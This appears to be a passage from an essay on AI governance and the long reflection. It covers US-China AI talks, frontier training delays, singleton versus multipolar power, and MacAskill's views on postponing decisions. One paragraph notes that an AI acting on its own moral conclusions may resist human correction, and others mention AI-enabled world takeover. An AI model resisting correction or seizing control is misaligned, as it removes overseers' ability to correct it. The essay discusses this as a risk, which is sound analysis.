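Later that month, Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought this might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. In November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi asked for closer coordination and Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. His account also mentioned new American restrictions on chips that same week.

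On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help improve later ones (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). But he still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The blogger thezvi complained that the evaluators were not getting all the access the companies had promised (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

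These steps could prevent some accidents and misunderstandings, but they fall far short of an agreement to pause AI development. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone can't do so for much longer than that without being overtaken. By the end of November, neither government had accepted a limit on the pace of AI development.

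### One power or several

A singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, would have no rivals to fight or fall behind, but nobody to correct its mistakes either. If it had a 25% chance of settling permanently on values that ruin the future, it would lose a quarter of the future on average. Ten independent powers that each controlled a tenth of the future and had the same chance of error would lose as much on average, but the chance of losing everything would fall from 25% to about one in a million.

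Having several powers is better than having one if those that go wrong can learn from those that don't, but worse if bad values spread faster than good ones or the powers destroy one another first. Suppose learning would raise the expected value of a future with ten powers from 75% to 95% of the best possible, provided they avoid a catastrophic war. They would then do better than the singleton as long as their chance of avoiding such a war stayed above 79%. If each power added a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 1% combined, that chance would stay above 79% for about 24 years. If the combined risk were 0.01% a year, it would stay above 79% for about 2,400 years.

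The comparison leaves out the danger of creating a singleton. One power might have to defeat all the others, and its attempt could start the war that a singleton was supposed to prevent. Rivals could also unite voluntarily. But if they trusted one another enough to share a government, they could probably also agree to limit their most dangerous weapons, and would then have less need for a shared government.

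## Can some decisions be made now while others wait?

A civilization faces thousands of separate decisions, and it doesn't have to make them all at the same time. People can stockpile vaccines this year and wait centuries to decide how to divide up distant galaxies. A civilization that can't safely postpone everything may still be able to postpone the choices that most need thought.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, applies this distinction to the problems that AI may bring. They accept that some problems can be left to superintelligent AI. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for instance, helps only until AI can search much faster. But other problems will arrive before such AI does, and some chances to solve them will disappear. They therefore reject the general claim that people need only make superintelligent AI safe, on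 the grounds that nothing else will matter if that fails and the AI can solve everything else if it succeeds.

Three questions help to separate the decisions that should come soon from those that should wait. Does postponing the decision prolong exposure to a danger? Would more deliberation improve it? Could people undo it afterwards? The answers for four decisions are roughly these:

| Decision | Does delay prolong exposure? | Does deliberation improve it? | Can people undo it? | Sensible course |
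|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences | Yes | A little | Mostly | Act now |
| World enforcement body | Yes, if nothing milder works | Yes | Perhaps not | Start small and temporary |
| Launch of a superintelligent system | Somewhat | Yes | Probably not | Wait while preparation pays |
| Division of resources in space | Hardly | Yes | Probably not | Wait, but agree now not to grab them |

### Four decisions

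On Ord's estimate, defences that halved the existential risk from engineered pandemics would remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk in their first 50 years, and a 50-year delay would forgo all of that reduction. People can see that such defences are worth having without a theory of value, and a city that regrets testing its sewage for pathogens can stop. But some work described as pandemic defence is harder to justify now because it can't be undone. For example, scientists who publish the details of a dangerous virus so that others can prepare a vaccine can't withdraw them later.

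An enforcement body is a harder case, because both delay and haste could do great harm. One solution is to found a temporary body now and decide its permanent form later. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives the precedent of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. After five years its members started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States agreed to join partly because the initial terms were temporary.

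Intelsat had no police, but a temporary body that commanded armies and advanced AI might reach what Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity", like the dictator described earlier who turned ten years in power into permanent rule. It could do so before its first renewal date, regardless of the rules for dissolving it. A temporary body therefore seems safest if it can inspect but not command, and most dangerous if governments set it up just before AI makes permanent rule possible.

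The earlier timing rule indicates when a superintelligent system is safe enough to launch, but the launch may settle other questions too. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that if the system has fixed values, people must answer the important moral questions before they launch it. If it obeys its owners and lets them change its goals, those questions can wait, but whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world. The essay therefore argues that a long reflection after the launch would require putting the system under impartial control beforehand. It favours a global pause, which would give people time to work on all of these problems at once. It concedes that a pause may be hard to achieve and leaves open whether campaigning for one is the best use of effort. One reader would rather save the pause for when AI can do much of the work.

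MacAskill suggests giving AI systems a good way of reasoning about ethics rather than a finished set of values. A system with a slightly mistaken method may correct it, whereas a system with slightly mistaken values would probably try to keep them. This would leave more questions open after the launch, but he acknowledges that companies want their systems to be predictable, and that a system that acts on its own moral conclusions may resist correction by people.

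The case for waiting is strongest for the division of space, because a year's delay loses almost nothing and the questions are very difficult. Forethought asks whether everyone should receive an equal share, whether future generations and digital minds should have one, and whether owners may create beings that suffer. Mistakes could last indefinitely if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks plausible.

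If governments did nothing, though, the first country or company to arrive would probably keep what it took. Even within the solar system, it might gain a billion times the energy that the Earth receives from sunlight, and so dominate everyone else without a war. To postpone the division, governments have to agree fairly soon not to make claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that missions beyond the solar system should require broad international consent. They expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A rule could also take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's, which would make it easier for today's companies to accept.

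Delaying a decision can permanently remove an option. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and neither knows which will win. Both might promise that the winner will leave the loser 20% of the world's resources, since most people prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make that promise. They therefore have to agree before the race ends, even if the details would benefit from another decade of thought.

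### How long a better decision is worth waiting for

The following example uses invented figures that come from no published source, because nobody has measured how quickly deliberation improves a choice. Suppose that an immediate choice would capture 50% of the value people could attain, and that deliberation closes the remaining gap by 1% a year. After T years, the share captured is

v(T) = 1 − 0.5 exp(−0.01T)

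Suppose also that making the choice would end a hazard of r a year. Timing the choice is then the same problem as timing a dangerous step, with lost value in place of the step's risk, so people should decide when the gap has shrunk to r / (r + 0.01).

| Hazard that the decision would end | Best wait | Value captured by the choice | Chance of surviving the wait | Expected share of attainable value |
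|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 390 years | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 0.1% a year | 170 years | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| 1% a year | none | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The only risk that counts against waiting is the risk the decision would remove. If civilization faces a 0.1% existential risk each year but the decision would remove only a tenth of it, the best wait is 390 years rather than 170. If the decision would remove none of it, as may be true of dividing the galaxies, the risk is no reason to hurry. This holds only if most of the value lies far in the future. If Thorstad is right that risk may never fall, the years spent deliberating could be a large part of all the years people have left.

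Faster deliberation shortens most waits and makes waiting worthwhile in some cases where it wasn't before. If AI advisers helped people close the gap by 10% a year, the best wait at a hazard of 0.1% would fall from 170 years to 39. At a hazard of 1%, the best wait would rise from zero to 17 years, and the expected share would rise from 50% to 77%. MacAskill therefore wants people to speed up the development of AI that can check facts, make forecasts and reason about difficult concepts. A reader of the essay on pausing warned that a system could surpass people in other fields and still be poor at philosophy, in which case people might never reach the faster rate.

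The example assumes that enough deliberation would eventually find the best choice, but people may never converge on it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that he and Moorhouse see the best possible future as a narrow target that humanity could easily miss. If deliberation could never capture more than 70% of the attainable value, the best wait at a hazard of 0.1% would be about 115 years, and the expected share would be 57%, only seven percentage points more than from choosing immediately.

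Moral views could also get worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether today's values might be a lucky accident that another 1,000 years would undo. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't a random walk, because good arguments influence what people believe, but he called their influence "a weak force". That may be enough over a very long time, but only if stronger forces don't push the other way.

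Progress might also slow down. Suppose the gap closes by 1% in the first year but shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + 0.01t), so that halving it takes 100 years and halving it again takes 200. At a hazard of 0.1%, the best wait falls slightly, from 170 years to 150. At 0.01%, it grows from 390 years to about 630, because each year of waiting adds so little risk that even slow progress is worth waiting for.

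A changing hazard has a larger effect. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 1% a year, the best wait is 92 years. If it falls by 1% a year instead, another year of deliberation is always worth its risk. People deciding when to stop would have to keep re-estimating both the danger and their own progress. They might continue while new arguments were still changing minds, and choose a compromise in advance in case they never agreed. But a change of mind isn't always an improvement, so they could prolong a fruitless discussion by following this rule.

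### Reflecting while life goes on

In these calculations, deliberation comes before a decision. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a way to do both together. He thinks a full long reflection is unlikely, but sees it as an ideal that people could approximate by building a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms and values tend to win out over time. Free speech would help, and so would political experiments such as charter cities, which run under their own laws and can test rival ideas of a good society. This reflection would have no set start date, and ordinary life would continue during it.

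In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill argues that if some lock-in is unavoidable, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". A review in Prospect agrees and recommends encouraging reason, reflection and empathy instead of staking the future on one political, sexual or religious morality. The Crooked Timber essay objects that MacAskill neglects the importance of conscience. People whose consciences are already settled may see little to explore, and a world that rewards open-mindedness isn't neutral towards them.

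MacAskill acknowledges the related paradox that a morally exploratory world has to lock in a few institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more complete lock-in. Locking them in is also an early decision, though a much smaller one than choosing a final set of values. It wouldn't ensure that the best ideas won, since groups like Carlsmith's locusts might still spread fastest.

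MacAskill's more recent idea of viatopia concerns where society should head in the meantime. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) contrasts it with two alternatives. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks this is inadequate when many large problems arrive together, because it gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for safety. He compares viatopia to the high ground that lost travellers should head for, even if they don't know their final destination.

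He suggests that such a society would have things that are useful whatever its people eventually want, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also thinks it should preserve a wide range of possible futures and let better arguments win. Besides a long reflection, he mentions a "grand bargain" that would divide the universe's resources among different value systems. The list is provisional and doesn't include a way to weigh one good against another. For example, faster AI development may bring abundance sooner but also raise the risk of catastrophe.

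How much people must settle early depends partly on how much of the future this century will determine. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of developments such as the settlement of space, the design of new kinds of minds, and rulers who never die, rather than human extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, about two thirds of the variance will remain for later generations.

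*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that such events might have lasting effects, but argues that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would predictably change the future's expected value. This objection counts more against steering the future than against waiting, because people who can't tell which permanent arrangement would be better have more reason to delay choosing one.

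### Safety and open options at every stage

Making some decisions now and leaving others for later doesn't fully answer an objection reported in the EA Forum entry on the long reflection: safety and open options conflict too often for a separate safety stage to make sense. MacAskill concedes that some of his proposals may conflict with reducing existential risk. For example, a single project to build superintelligence might avoid a reckless race but could also concentrate power among very few people.

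Even without a clean sequence, people can compare what each measure gains with what it forecloses. Suppose the existential risk over some period is 10%, and vaccines, an international inspectorate and universal surveillance would each remove three percentage points of it. Vaccines foreclose nothing, the inspectorate permanently forecloses 1% of the future's value, and surveillance permanently forecloses 5%. Adopting vaccines raises the expected value of the future from 90% to 93% of the best possible, and adding the inspectorate raises it to 95%. Adding surveillance would lower it to 93%, so people should adopt only vaccines and the inspectorate.

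Reversibility can change that answer. If there were an even chance that people would later abolish the surveillance and recover everything lost to it, its expected loss would be 2.5%, and adopting it would bring the total to 95.6%. Nobody could estimate such losses to within a percentage point, so close cases will still require judgment. But the measures with the smallest expected losses are fairly easy to identify, and people can adopt those without resolving the rest.

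### Whether a common reflection will ever happen

More fundamentally, humanity may never reflect together. Civilization has mostly followed people's immediate interests, and no common process has ever steered it. People who are certain of their values would see little point in reflecting on them, and others might join but leave once the discussion turned against them. Even if everyone took part, they could end in deadlock, or a ruthless group could take over the process.

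In a comment on viatopia, Charbel Raphael says he thinks a shared culture is the hardest part, because shared values usually come from history, not design. He would combine a shared culture with many local experiments and a budget for urgent problems. He is somewhat hopeful, since the Charter of the United Nations gave countries common aims without making them alike. But it took a world war to produce the Charter, and a civilization can't count on surviving another catastrophe like that.

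The growth of cooperation over the past 1,000 years gives some reason for hope. Modern states organize hundreds of millions of people, and great abundance might make sharing easier. But a plan that depends on people reflecting together in the future is risky. If that reflection never happens, today's values and institutions will shape many of the permanent choices, so people have good reason to examine them now.

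Postponing particular decisions requires much less agreement than postponing all of them. Governments could bar missions to other stars for fifty years without sharing a moral outlook or deliberating together. They would need only the consent of the few powers able to launch such missions and some way to detect a launch.
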